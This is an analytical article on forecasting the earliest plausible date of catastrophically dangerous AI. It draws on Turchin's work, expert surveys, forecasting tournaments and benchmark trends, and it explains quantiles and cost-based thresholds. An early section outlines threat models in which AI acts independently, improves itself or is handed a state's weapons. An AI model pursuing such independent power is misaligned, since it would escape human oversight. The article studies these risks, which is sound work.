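# Estimating the earliest plausible date of dangerous AI from surveys, capability trends, computing power and models of history

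## What counts as dangerous AI, and why its earliest date is a separate question

AI timelines are estimates of when artificial intelligence will reach a stated level of ability. The level is usually human-level AI, which does nearly all cognitive tasks as well as people, or artificial general intelligence (AGI), a looser term for much the same thing. Forecasters mostly give a median, the year by which they think arrival is as likely as not. A smaller literature estimates the earliest date worth preparing for. Alexey Turchin covers this question most fully in *Assessing the future plausibility of future catastrophically dangerous AI*, published in the journal *Futures* in 2019, and in his revised version, *Catastrophically Dangerous AI is Possible Before 2030* (2021).

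The most likely date of dangerous AI and its earliest plausible date can be far apart, even in one person's view. Someone may think that dangerous AI will most likely arrive in the 2050s and still see a one in twenty chance of it within a few years. Turchin complains that people plan around the most likely date when they should plan around the earliest plausible one.

### What makes an AI dangerous

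Turchin defines dangerous AI as AI powerful enough to create a risk of global catastrophe. He chose the term to avoid disputes about what counts as general intelligence. The system need not be an AGI or conscious. It could lack some human trait and therefore fail a Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a human in conversation, and Turchin thinks lacking that trait might make it more dangerous.

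Turchin describes three types of dangerous AI. The first speeds up dangerous research, in biotechnology for example, or makes existing military technology more effective, and the people who use it cause the harm. The second acts independently in the world, probably through the internet, and does most tasks better than people. Turchin expects it to need a good model of the world and a command of human language. The third, which he considers the most important, improves itself, and each improvement makes the next one easier, a process known as an intelligence explosion. In 2021 he added a case that doesn't require an intelligence explosion, in which a state hands its surveillance, planning and weapons to an AI system. That AI would not have to escape or outwit anyone, because its owners would already be supplying it with data, money and arms.

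Under this definition, AI is dangerous once it is able to cause a catastrophe, even if it never does. Turchin compares this to global nuclear war, which was possible for decades but did not happen. His date therefore marks the start of a period of risk, and any catastrophe could come later. This makes the date hard to check afterwards, because the ability could appear without anybody noticing.

Turchin also thinks that causing a catastrophe becomes easier as other technologies improve. If he is right, AI becomes dangerous when its growing abilities reach this falling level of difficulty, and a forecast that assumes the difficulty is fixed will predict too late a date.

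### Probability over dates, and two ways of growing

A forecaster who doesn't know when dangerous AI will arrive can still assign probabilities to different dates. Suppose $F(t)$ is the probability that it has arrived by date $t$. $F(t)$ starts near zero and rises over time, but it need not reach 1, because dangerous AI may never arrive. A quantile is the date at which $F(t)$ reaches a given value, such as 0.05 for the 5 per cent quantile or 0.5 for the median. An earliest plausible date is a low quantile, typically 5 or 10 per cent. If the forecaster's 5 per cent date is right, there is a 95 per cent chance that dangerous AI will not have arrived by then, so the date is not a prediction of when it will arrive.

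Low quantiles depend heavily on how unsure the forecaster is. Suppose one person spreads the probability evenly between 15 and 25 years from now, and another spreads it evenly between now and 40 years from now. Both have a median of 20 years, but the first person's 5 per cent date is 15.5 years away and the second's is 2 years away.

Much of the evidence about $F$ comes from trends. A quantity that grows exponentially grows by the same percentage every year, so it has a fixed doubling time $T$, and

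$$X(t) = X_0 \, 2^{t/T}.$$

If a quantity doubles every $T$ years, it takes $T \log_2 M$ years to reach $M$ times its present level. With a doubling time of one year, a thousandfold increase takes about ten years. Because the wait depends on the logarithm of $M$, a large error in the target changes the date relatively little. If the forecaster has set the target a thousand times too low, the date moves back by only another ten years. The date is much more sensitive to the doubling time, since the wait doubles if that turns out to be two years instead of one.

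Hyperbolic growth is a different animal. Here the percentage rate itself rises with size. In the simplest case $dX/dt = kX^2$, which has the solution

$$X(t) = \frac{1}{k\,(t_s - t)}.$$

Each doubling takes half as long as the one before. If the singularity date $t_s$ is 100 years away, $X$ doubles in 50 years, again in the next 25, and again in the next 12.5, and it passes every finite value before $t_s$. An exponential curve, by contrast, stays finite at every date. No population or economy can become infinite, so a singularity date can show at most that the old pattern must break by then. It doesn't show what will replace that pattern.

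### The argument for an early date

Turchin compares the problem to a bridge, where an engineer needs to know the earliest time it could fail and the median date of collapse is of little use. Half of the probability lies before the median, so an AI safety programme that is ready on the median date will be too late in half of the cases. Turchin assumes that any superintelligence whose goals conflict with ours threatens a global catastrophe, and concludes that people who prepare for the median date will die in half of the cases.

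The arithmetic is right, but the bridge analogy needs some care. A bridge can fall down on the day it opens, so the earliest *possible* date of collapse is always today, and engineers work with a failure probability small enough to tolerate. The same is true of AI. Turchin takes survey forecasts in which the probability of human-level AI rises by about 1.25 percentage points a year, and divides by 365 to get a chance of roughly 0.003 per cent for tomorrow. He cites a 2004 argument by Kent that even the smallest risk of a global catastrophe is unacceptable, and by that standard tomorrow's risk is already too high. But he sets this standard aside, arguing that little can be done about tomorrow, and that rushed moves such as a quick attempt at a ban would probably fail and damage slower work that has a better chance.

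So "earliest" has no meaning without a probability threshold. Turchin suggests 5 per cent of cumulative probability, which he calls a minimum acceptable level of risk, though it works as a maximum. For comparison, he cites an estimate that full-scale nuclear war has a probability of around 1 per cent a year, which adds up to 5 per cent in about five years, and he concludes that AI deserves a comparable effort at prevention. In the revision, he is inconsistent about the threshold. He ties the earliest date to 10 per cent in the abstract, keeps 5 per cent in the argument, and writes of "the first few per cents" in an opening note. On the survey slope above, going from 5 to 10 per cent moves the date from four years away to eight, which is a large difference for someone planning a research programme.

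Early dates also roll forward. Suppose the 5 per cent date comes, four years on, and dangerous AI has not arrived. The remaining 95 per cent of the probability has to be rescaled, and the new 5 per cent date lies another 3.8 years ahead. A forecaster who never changes the slope can repeat this for a long time without strictly being wrong. By 2021 Turchin conceded that some of his earliest dates, in 2021 and 2022, had clearly failed, and he put the new one closer to 2025. One early date that passes without dangerous AI is weak evidence against a method, but several from the same method would be stronger evidence, and the method's user ought to say in advance how many would count.

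### Deriving the threshold from costs

Turchin picks his 5 per cent by judgement, but one could instead derive it using a standard result from inventory theory. In the textbook case, a newsvendor must order papers before knowing how many customers will come, and loses different amounts on an unsold paper and a missed sale.

Let $x$ be the date by which preparations against dangerous AI should be ready. Suppose that each year of being ready too early costs $c$, in money, in talent and in other work left undone, and that each year of being too late costs $L$. Now consider moving $x$ one year later. With probability $1 - F(x)$ the AI has not arrived yet, and the move saves $c$. With probability $F(x)$ it has arrived, and the move costs $L$. Moving the date later pays for as long as the expected saving is larger than the expected loss, so the best date is the one where they balance:

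$$c\,\bigl(1 - F(x)\bigr) = L\,F(x), \qquad \text{which gives} \qquad F(x) = \frac{c}{c + L}.$$

If each year of being late is 19 times as bad as each year of being early ($L = 19c$), the best target is the 5 per cent quantile. It is the 10 per cent quantile if $L = 9c$, the 1 per cent quantile if $L = 99c$, and the median if $L = c$. This is arguably a better argument than the bridge, because it shows that a planner who uses the median implicitly assumes a year too late is no worse than a year too early, which hardly anyone would defend for a global catastrophe.

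The formula can also favour a later date. $L$ is the loss that timely preparation would have averted, so it shrinks if dangerous AI might arrive without doing harm, or if the preparations would not have worked. If only one arrival in ten leads to a catastrophe that preparation could have stopped, the ratio of 19 drops to 1.9, and the best target moves from the 5 per cent quantile to the 34 per cent quantile. Turchin partly acknowledges this when he allows that a superintelligence might gain little from killing people.

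Measuring the harm of a catastrophe by years of lateness is also odd, because being late by a month may be as bad as being late by a decade. If lateness of any length causes the same fixed loss $K$, the same reasoning leads to postponing for as long as the chance of arrival in the coming year, given no arrival so far, stays below $c/K$. On the survey slope of 1.25 points a year, $K = 60c$ gives a target date 20 years away, while $K = 80c$ gives today. The yearly chance hardly changes over that period, so a small change in $c/K$ can move the date a long way. A planner who assumes a fixed loss should probably distrust any single date and look at the yearly chance directly.

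### Which danger, and how soon

The earliest date also depends on the type of danger. Turchin and Denkenberger (2018), in *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence*, argue that different kinds of catastrophe dominate at different stages of AI development. In the 2021 revision, Turchin roughly estimates that narrow AI that helps with dangerous research might appear within about five years of his writing, and AI that improves itself independently in about ten. Both count as dangerous AI, so the estimate shifts by about five years depending on which is meant.

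A planner who cares about all the types of dangerous AI has to combine their probabilities. If three types each have an independent 2 per cent chance of arriving by some year, the chance that at least one has arrived by then is 5.9 per cent. The 5 per cent date for dangerous AI in general can therefore be earlier than the 5 per cent date for any single type.

Turchin mostly avoids this by noting that the types cluster around human-level AI, which lets him use forecasts of human-level AI as a stand-in. The resulting date can be too late, because narrow AI could be dangerous long before a machine can do most human work. It can also be too early, because, as he concedes, human-level AI may take years to develop into a dangerous superintelligence. So treating a 5 per cent date for human-level AI from a survey of AI researchers as a 5 per cent date for dangerous AI requires an argument beyond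 the survey itself.

### Doubts about the early tail

Some people who take the danger seriously decline to give dates. *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, recalls the physicist Leo Szilard, who wrote a letter in 1939 to warn the United States about nuclear weapons. Szilard was right about the weapon, but he could not have predicted that the first one would be ready for testing in six years. Declining to give dates conflicts with Turchin's position less than it seems to, because someone who cannot name the year has a wide distribution over possible dates, and a wide distribution has early low quantiles, as with the second of the two forecasters above. But this also means an early date can result mostly from ignorance, with very little evidence that dangerous AI is close.

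In *Thoughts on short timelines* (2018), Baumann puts the chance of AGI within ten years at no more than 1 to 2 per cent (Turchin, citing him, reports it as under 1). He rejects the common argument for a figure like 10 per cent, which is that nobody knows, so nobody should be confident. The same reasoning, he replies, would give 10 per cent to advanced nanotechnology, to a major nuclear catastrophe and to the collapse of the financial system, and a long enough list would make it nearly certain that something extraordinary will happen within the decade. Ten independent events, each with a 10 per cent chance, give a 65 per cent chance of at least one. He prefers to extrapolate from the record. Technologies that attract serious investment tend to improve smoothly, and he saw no breakthrough towards general intelligence since AlphaGo, the Go program that beat the champion Lee Sedol in March 2016.

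In the first comment under the post, Turchin apparently replied that the computing power behind the largest AI systems had been doubling every 3.5 months since about 2012, and linked to his own paper arguing for a 10 per cent chance. The two men therefore disagree about the shape of $F$. They could accept the same threshold and still differ by decades, because at a constant rate Baumann's figure puts the 5 per cent date 25 to 50 years after 2018. Baumann's reading of the record looks weaker now, since the language model GPT-3, which Turchin in 2021 took as proof that powerful general-purpose AI was possible, came out within two years of the post. His point about ignorance does not depend on that reading and still holds. Estimating a low quantile requires positive evidence for the probability assigned to the early years.

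*AI going rogue?* (Bareis, Ackerl and Heil, 2026) reviews 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI (the risk of human extinction or a comparable disaster). Bareis and colleagues object to putting numbers on this risk, including Turchin's 5 per cent, because they think such figures make speculation look objective and precise. This criticism seems misplaced when applied to the threshold, which is the amount of risk somebody is willing to run and so can't be falsely precise. It applies better to $F$, where a figure such as 1.25 points a year looks like a measurement but is an average of opinions. Bareis and colleagues also argue that attention is scarce, and that attention to a speculative future is taken away from harms that AI already causes. In terms of the formula, they are saying that $c$ is larger than Turchin's readers tend to suppose.

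### What haste costs

Getting ready early may mean slowing AI down until safety work catches up, but delay has its own risks. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) compares those risks with the benefits of delay. It separates state risks, such as asteroids and nuclear war, which build up for as long as the world stays vulnerable, from step risks, which come all at once with a particular event such as the creation of the first superintelligence. The paper initially guesses that a superintelligence built in 2022 would have had a 50 per cent chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each further year of research on aligning AI with human aims lowers that chance by about one percentage point. A year's delay adds a state risk of only about 0.003 per cent, some 300 times smaller than that reduction.

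On those numbers, delay is better by a wide margin, but the comparison gets closer once other new technologies are included. Using estimates from Toby Ord's book *The Precipice*, the paper puts the step risks from engineered pandemics and other human-made dangers at about 8 per cent this century, against 10 per cent for AI. An aligned superintelligence might help people through those dangers, so if they are larger than the risk from AI, or growing, a faster arrival could lower the total risk. Much of this argument depends on the figure of one percentage point a year, a guess that the paper calls very uncertain. The figure does suggest a size for $L$, with a year of missing research adding about one percentage point of existential risk. Nobody seems to have made a comparable estimate of $c$.

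Even a correct early date does not determine how much effort to devote to preparing for it. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a research note, proposes weighing each scenario by its probability and by how much good the effort would do if that scenario came true. Effort can do little good when time is short. If dangerous AI is two years away, a ten-year research programme is of little use, and only cruder measures remain. Turchin's 2019 article similarly sets aside the hope of a complete theory of safe AI and lists fallbacks such as international agreements and controls on what AI systems can do.

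Publishing an early date to warn of an AI race may itself be hasty if it starts that race. *Predictions of the Near-Term Global Catastrophic Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, an earlier draft of Turchin's paper, predicted roughly human-level performance around 2022 to 2024 and perhaps some form of superintelligent AI before 2030. When the draft was discussed on the forum LessWrong, a commenter suggested the title "Catastrophically dangerous AI is plausible before 2030". The reviewers for *Futures* instead recommended removing the concrete dates because they might encourage states to pursue AI capabilities. The article came out in 2019 under its milder title, though the manuscript Turchin archived still has a table with years in it. Two years later, he judged that the hazard had passed because states had already committed to AI and other people had published similar forecasts, and he then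 used a title very close to the commenter's.

### The lines of evidence

Once dangerous AI has a definition and a threshold, the curve $F$ still has to be estimated. Turchin uses several lines of evidence, each with its own data and assumptions: surveys of experts, trends in the performance and size of neural networks, growth in the computing power available for AI (which he compares with estimates for the human brain), and hyperbolic models of long-run history. He adds an analogy with the nuclear arms race of the 1940s and a more speculative argument that treats the present as a random moment in the history of AI research. The agreement of these lines of evidence on the 2020s is a large part of his case. He calls them only partly independent, because the experts who answer the surveys have been watching the same technological trends.

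## Expert surveys and forecasting panels

Expert surveys come closest to measuring $F$ directly, because respondents state probabilities themselves, so no trend has to be converted into one. Some of the surveys' early dates have already passed, which allows a limited check of their accuracy. Nearly all are about human-level AI, and small changes in how it is defined can move the answers by decades.

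The longest survey series is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which Katja Grace leads at the research project AI Impacts. It polls people who have published at leading AI venues. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* lists 352 respondents in 2016, 738 in 2022, 2,778 in 2023 and 1,580 in the latest round, conducted in December 2024 and published in September 2026. The central question is about high-level machine intelligence, a stage at which "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Respondents must assume that science continues without major disruption, so a war or a long political pause could delay the real event without making their forecasts wrong.

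### How three answers become a curve

Each respondent in these surveys gives three pairs of a year and a probability, not a whole probability curve. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) describes two formats. With fixed probabilities, respondents say how many years it will take for the chance of high-level machine intelligence to reach 10, 50 and 90 per cent. With fixed years, they give the chance that it will exist 10, 20 and 40 years from now.

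The analysts then fit a smooth curve to each person's three points. They generally use the gamma distribution, a family of curves with a shape $k$ and a time scale $\theta$:

$$F_i(t) = \frac{1}{\Gamma(k)} \int_0^{t/\theta} u^{k-1} e^{-u}\, du.$$

Finally, they average the $n$ fitted curves, date by date:

$$\bar F(t) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} F_i(t).$$

Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that both steps involve judgement. This is tolerable for a median, since respondents have given answers on either side of it, but less so for the early tail.

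Suppose two respondents both see a 10 per cent chance of AI within ten years, but one expects even odds after about 32 years and the other after about 66. A gamma curve fitted to the first person's answers ($k = 2$) reaches 5 per cent after 6.7 years, while one fitted to the second person's ($k = 1$) reaches it after 4.9. The person who expects AI much later therefore gets the earlier 5 per cent date, even though neither said how the chance was spread over the first ten years. The difference comes entirely from their views about the distant future, which change the early part of the fitted curve as well.

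Averaging forecasts can give an early date more weight than most respondents would give it. If nine people in ten see no chance of dangerous AI within five years and the tenth sees a 50 per cent chance, the average is 5 per cent, and the group's 5 per cent date is five years away. Yet the typical member thinks nothing will happen by then. Averaging isn't necessarily a mistake, because a planner who can't tell which respondent is right should probably consider all of their views. But the early tail of the averaged curve mostly reflects the size and confidence of the minority who think dangerous AI could come soon.

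### Turchin's straight line

Turchin took his slope of 1.25 percentage points a year from the 2016 survey by Grace and colleagues. On average, respondents gave high-level machine intelligence a 10 per cent chance of arriving within nine years and a 50 per cent chance within 45. Turchin read their averaged curve as almost straight between 5 and 25 years ahead. Counting from 2017, he got a probability of 6.25 per cent before 2022 and 12.5 per cent before 2027. At the same rate, the probability reaches his 5 per cent threshold after four years, in 2021.

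This is close enough as a reading of the graph. The 10 per cent date alone gives a slope of 1.1 points a year, which would put the 5 per cent date only about six months later. (Turchin's figure for 2030, "almost 15 percent", is below the 16.25 per cent his line would give.) But his 5 per cent date, four years out, is outside the stretch he describes as straight and well before the earliest year in the fixed-years questions. He considers the objection that the early part of the curve is noise, and answers that discarding it would be arbitrary and that taking the data at face value is more prudent.

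He reasonably objects to rounding the early years down to zero. But the data contain only three answers per person, and the shape of the curve near the start comes largely from the gamma distribution fitted to them. It seems fair to say that researchers in 2016 gave roughly a 10 per cent probability to the coming decade. The survey data are little help in dividing that probability among the individual years, which we would need to do to find the date by which the cumulative probability reaches 5 per cent.

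### Early dates and medians since 2007

The surveys before 2016 were smaller and less uniform. Bruce Klein's online poll of 2007 asked people to pick the period in which AI would surpass human-level intelligence. Because each person picked one period, nobody gave a date by which they thought this had a 10 per cent chance of happening. The date by which the earliest tenth of voters expected AI would measure disagreement between people rather than each person's uncertainty, since a group of identical, very unsure forecasters would show no disagreement.

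Seth Baum, Ben Goertzel and Ted Goertzel questioned 21 people at a 2009 AGI conference, most of whom presumably thought AGI was worth working on. Müller and Bostrom (2025) surveyed four groups in 2012 and 2013 and reported the results in *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, which first appeared in 2016. They asked about machines that could carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person, a lower bar than doing every task. Both teams reported the median of the individual answers, whereas AI Impacts takes its dates from the averaged curve.

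| Survey | Respondents | 10 per cent date | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Klein, 2007 | open online poll | none | 2030–2050 |
| Baum and colleagues, 2009 | 21 | 2020 | 2040 |
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | 170 | 2022 | 2040 |
| AI Impacts, 2016 | 352 | 2025 | 2061 |
| AI Impacts, 2022 | 738 | late 2020s | 2059 |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | 2,778 | 2027 | 2047 |
| AI Impacts, December 2024 | 1,580 | – | 2042 |

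The 2022 median comes from AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), which gives it as a wait of 36.6 years. The 2023 dates come from the paper on that round, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). For the latest round, the Hungarian news site Portfolio gives a median but no 10 per cent date in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026).

Between 2016 and 2023 the 10 per cent date moved two years later, so the wait until that date shrank from nine years to four. The wait until the median date shrank much more, from 45 years in 2016 to 18 at the end of 2024. The largest drop came between the 2022 and 2023 rounds, which took place before and after the release of ChatGPT. AI Impacts also widened its pool from two publication venues to six between those rounds, so some of the drop might come from asking different people.

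All of these dates come from questions about tasks. AI Impacts also asks some respondents when machines could be built to do any *occupation* better and more cheaply than human workers. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports that the 2023 survey put the chance of this at 10 per cent by 2037 and 50 per cent by 2116. In December 2024 the median for occupations was 2098, 56 years later than the median for tasks, according to Portfolio.

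The gap between the two dates is hard to explain. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that could do every task could also do every occupation, and the date for occupations should, if anything, be earlier. Grace's team doesn't know why it is so much later. Perhaps "every task" makes people think of a list of exercises, while "occupation" makes them think of everything a surgeon or schoolteacher deals with in a week. A planner in 2023 who wanted the date by which the chance reached 10 per cent could have taken 2027 from the question about tasks or 2037 from the question about occupations.

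Critics have paid more attention to who answers the surveys. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* suggested that the 2023 round may have leaned towards an alarmist view. AI Impacts' *FAQ* replies that the invitation didn't mention risk, that 15 per cent of the people contacted took part, and that 95 per cent of those who answered any question reached the last page. Respondents who had hardly thought about the effects of smarter-than-human machines gave a median 5 per cent chance of human extinction or a similar disaster, the same as everyone else.

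That is a decent defence of the risk figures. The known gaps in the sample could bias the dates in either direction. Researchers who took their first degree in Asia were 84 per cent as likely as average to respond in 2023, and they expected high-level machine intelligence sooner, so a fuller sample would have given earlier dates. In the December 2024 round, 2,052 of 19,874 invitations brought a reply, and Grace's team thinks that staff at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented because those companies now publish less. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, warns of a bias the other way, because surveys may attract researchers who are optimistic about what the field can achieve. None of these effects looks large enough to matter compared with the gap between tasks and occupations.

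### The 10 per cent dates that have passed

Three of the 10 per cent dates in the table (2020, 2022 and 2025) have passed, and machines still cannot do every task better and more cheaply than people, or carry out most professions as well as a typical person. This does not by itself show that the surveys were wrong, because they gave a 90 per cent chance that machines would not reach these milestones by those dates.

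But if the three forecasts were independent and each 10 per cent chance was exactly right, all three dates would pass without human-level AI with probability $0.9^3$, or about 73 per cent. A sceptic who gave early AI no chance would have predicted the same outcome with certainty. The record therefore favours the sceptic by a ratio of 1 to 0.73, or roughly 1.4 to 1, which should barely change anyone's mind. Twenty-nine independent 10 per cent dates would have to pass without human-level AI before such a record had less than a 5 per cent chance of occurring if the forecasts were accurate.

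The forecasts are also not independent. All three concern one event, and the people who made them work in the same field and watch the same progress. The only observation is that human-level AI had not arrived by the end of 2025. Drawing a straight line between each survey's 10 per cent date and its median gives a probability of arrival by then of 20 per cent for the 2009 conference, 17 per cent for Müller and Bostrom, and 10 per cent for the 2016 round. Even against the 2009 conference, the observation favours the sceptic by only 1.25 to 1.

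The fact that the surveys' early dates have passed without human-level AI doesn't refute the surveys, but it doesn't vindicate them either, since a true chance of 1 per cent would have produced the same result. It does count against anyone who was confident of an early arrival. If someone gave human-level AI a 90 per cent chance of arriving by 2025, its absence favours the sceptic's forecast over theirs by 10 to 1.

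The movement of the medians is more informative. A forecaster who learns only that AI has not arrived yet should move the median later, as happened with the rolling 5 per cent date in the previous section. AI Impacts' respondents moved theirs 19 years earlier over eight years, so they must have seen something they had not expected. Three revisions, one of them just two years, are probably too few to justify moving the median earlier now in anticipation of another revision in the same direction.

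The record of past predictions gives some reason to distrust the medians. In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala collected 95 dated predictions of human-level AI going back to the 1950s. More than a third placed it 15 to 25 years after the prediction, a range that includes the latest AI Impacts median of 18 years. Experts' dates looked much like those of non-experts, and predictions that had already failed looked much like those still open. The finding applies less obviously to early dates, because most of the people in the collection gave a single best guess and didn't say how likely a much earlier date was.

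### Forecasters who named a 5 per cent date

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make forecasts more accurate, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Over four months, 80 superforecasters (people with a strong record on shorter-run questions) and 89 experts made forecasts, argued in teams and revised their answers, with prizes for good arguments. They had to give the dates by which they thought an event had a 5, 50 and 95 per cent chance of happening, so the 5 per cent date came directly from the forecasters and not from extending a curve.

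Hadshar's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* reports forecasts of when a single system will be able to pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test, answer questions across many fields, solve interview-level programming problems and learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* within 100 hours of play. The superforecasters' median date was 2060, with a 5 per cent chance by 2035. The experts' median was 2046, with a 5 per cent chance by 2029. These are probably the best early dates from any forecasting exercise of the period, but a system might pass all these tests without being dangerous, and a very dangerous system might fail some of them.

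A different question in the same tournament asked whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI exists by 2030. The superforecasters gave this 1 per cent, the experts as a whole 3 per cent, and the AI specialists, of whom there were only five, 9 per cent. In January 2023 another forecasting group, Samotsvety, gave 31 per cent to AGI by 2030, using a definition built around a harder Turing test. Forecasts for 2030 made within about three months of each other therefore ranged from 1 to 31 per cent. The different definitions explain some of this gap, and the release of ChatGPT between the two forecasts may have contributed. Even so, the date by which AGI has a 5 per cent chance of existing could be well after 2030 on the superforecasters' estimate, but before 2030 on Samotsvety's.

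As participants discussed the date of advanced AI during the tournament, the spread of the superforecasters' median estimates shrank by 38 per cent, while the specialists' spread grew by 35 per cent.

People also seem to contradict themselves most when estimating low probabilities. After the tournament, the institute asked about AI that makes the world economy grow by more than 15 per cent in a year. The AI specialists gave this a 15 per cent chance by 2070, but gave growth of that size from *any* cause only a 5 per cent chance by 2100. The second probability should be at least as high as the first, because it covers more causes and a longer period. Hadshar found a milder form of the same contradiction among the superforecasters. An error of this size would hardly matter for judging whether an event is likely, but it could easily shift a 5 per cent date by decades.

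On the tournament questions that have since been resolved, the forecasters mostly expected slower progress than occurred. The AI specialists' median date for an AI system winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad was 2030, and the superforecasters' was 2035. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores in July 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute observes in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* (2026) that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is still substantially underestimating progress.

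If the same error affects forecasts of human-level AI, the earliest plausible dates are earlier than the ones forecasters give. But it may not, because benchmarks are the part of AI progress that developers can most easily target. A forecaster could predict every benchmark result too late and still be right that the remaining work will take a long time.

### Panels in 2026

The institute now runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes its monthly surveys of computer scientists, economists, technologists and the general public about AI's abilities, adoption and effects. In April and May 2026 the panel made forecasts about AGI, defined as AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation.

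The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives a median year for AGI of 2050 among the experts and 2047 among the superforecasters. Both medians are conditional on AGI arriving before 2100, where arrival means that most of the panellists agree that it exists. The experts' median probability of arrival before 2100 was 80 per cent. They therefore gave AGI roughly a $0.8 \times 0.5 = 0.4$ chance of arriving by 2050, so their unconditional median must be later. This calculation is approximate because the 80 per cent and the 2050 are medians of separate answers. The correction is smaller for early dates, where a 5 per cent chance of arrival overall corresponds to 6.25 per cent on the conditional curve.

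This kind of question is easy to misread, and the Forecasting Research Institute once did so itself. In an earlier survey, it asked experts what share of the panel would say in 2030 that AI had followed a "rapid" scenario. The average answer was 23 per cent, which the institute at first reported as the *probability* of rapid progress. The two can differ greatly. If everyone were certain that exactly 23 per cent of the panel would choose "rapid", the chance of a majority choosing it would be zero. A comment under the institute's *Introducing LEAP* records that it restored the original wording after a critic who writes as titotal objected.

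Metaculus, a website where anyone can enter forecasts, gives much earlier dates. When the tournament closed in October 2022, the site's median forecast was 2028 for a "weakly general" AI and 2040 for a stronger version. By February 2024, the date for the stronger version had moved nine years earlier, to 2031. On Metaculus's question list of 26 July 2026 it was slightly later, at October 2032, although AI had improved enormously in the meantime. The date for the weaker version was August 2028, almost the same as in 2022.

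Some of the tournament's forecasters thought Metaculus has an optimistic bias on AI. Other forecasters are bolder still. For example, *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) cites a November 2026 update from the AI Futures Project whose title puts an intelligence explosion in 2027.

A small poll from October 2026 shows how broadly researchers now use the term AGI. Playtech.ro's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian news report, describes a Cybernews survey of 103 researchers. Of these, 22.3 per cent said that AGI already exists, 24.3 per cent expected it within two years, and another 19.4 per cent expected it in three to five years. Yet 52.4 per cent said that reaching it would take a fundamental breakthrough, so some of those who expect AGI within five years must expect the breakthrough by then too.

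The poll defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, which is far less than *every* task. As in Klein's poll, the percentages are shares of respondents, so they cannot be used to derive a 5 per cent date. About a fifth of these researchers would say that AGI by this definition has arrived, so the check on expired dates depends on the definition used.

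### Asking about danger directly

Human-level AI is only a proxy for dangerous AI. AI Impacts asks about the danger directly, but its questions are too open-ended to show how early it could arrive. In December 2024 the median respondent gave a 10 per cent chance that future AI causes human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, up from 5 per cent a year earlier, according to Portfolio. That version has no deadline. In 2023 about a quarter of the respondents got a version limited to the next hundred years, according to AI Impacts, but that period is so long that the answers are almost no help in estimating the earliest date.

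*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) covers a much nearer period, 2025 to 2030. In late 2025, 272 experts took part in a three-round Delphi study, in which people answer, see a summary of the group's answers, and then revise their own. They rated 24 kinds of AI risk, including weapons and cyberattacks, dangerous capabilities and false information. For 18 of the 24, they put the chance of a catastrophic outcome in that period above 10 per cent if things continue as they are. With reasonable, cost-effective precautions, they put it above 10 per cent for five.

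On those figures, the 5 per cent date for dangerous AI would fall before 2030 for most of the risks on the list. MIT FutureTech's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) cautions that the categories overlap and that nobody should combine them into a single figure. A cyberattack by an AI with dangerous capabilities, for example, might count under two or three headings. It would therefore be wrong to treat the list as eighteen independent risks of 10 per cent each, which would make at least one catastrophe 85 per cent likely. But for any consistent forecaster, the overall chance is at least as high as the highest single one, and so above 10 per cent.

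The study's threshold for "catastrophic" is much lower than the global catastrophe in Turchin's definition. It requires either more than a million deaths or more than 100 billion dollars in losses, and a single bad hurricane can cost that much. A severe cyberattack on the banking system could pass the threshold without threatening civilisation. The respondents also specialise in assessing AI risk, and people who thought the risk negligible would mostly have chosen another subject.

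## Forecasts from benchmark scores and network size, 2016 to 2021

A forecaster who distrusts opinions can measure what AI systems do and extend the trend. Between 2016 and 2021 several people did this with scores on standard tests (benchmarks) and with the size of neural networks, the programs behind most modern AI, which learn from examples. They chose a quantity, estimated its doubling time from past values, decided which value counts as human-level, and calculated when the trend would reach it. This method gives a date but no probability, so the date can't serve as a quantile of $F$ until the forecaster also estimates how wrong the trend and the target might be. Turchin mostly skipped that step, and his 2019 summary lists 2022, from the combined network trends, as a 5 per cent date.

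Some of Turchin's data came from the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group that wanted to know which types of AI it should start engaging with on legal, political and safety grounds. Eckersley and Nasser (2017) collected hundreds of published results for the project in *Measuring the Progress of AI Research (Archived)*, which was last updated the same year. Turchin also drew on Shakirov (2016), who argued in *Review of state-of-the-arts in artificial intelligence with application to AI safety problem* that human-level AI was reasonably likely within 5 to 10 years (2021 to 2026).

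### Image recognition

ImageNet is a collection of labelled photographs. Systems are usually scored on it by top-5 error, the share of photographs whose correct label is not among the system's five best guesses. In Shakirov's table, this error falls from 25.8 per cent in 2011 to 3.6 per cent in 2015, halving every 1.4 years. The human error was 5.1 per cent, but AI Index's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2019* (2019) notes that this figure comes from one person.

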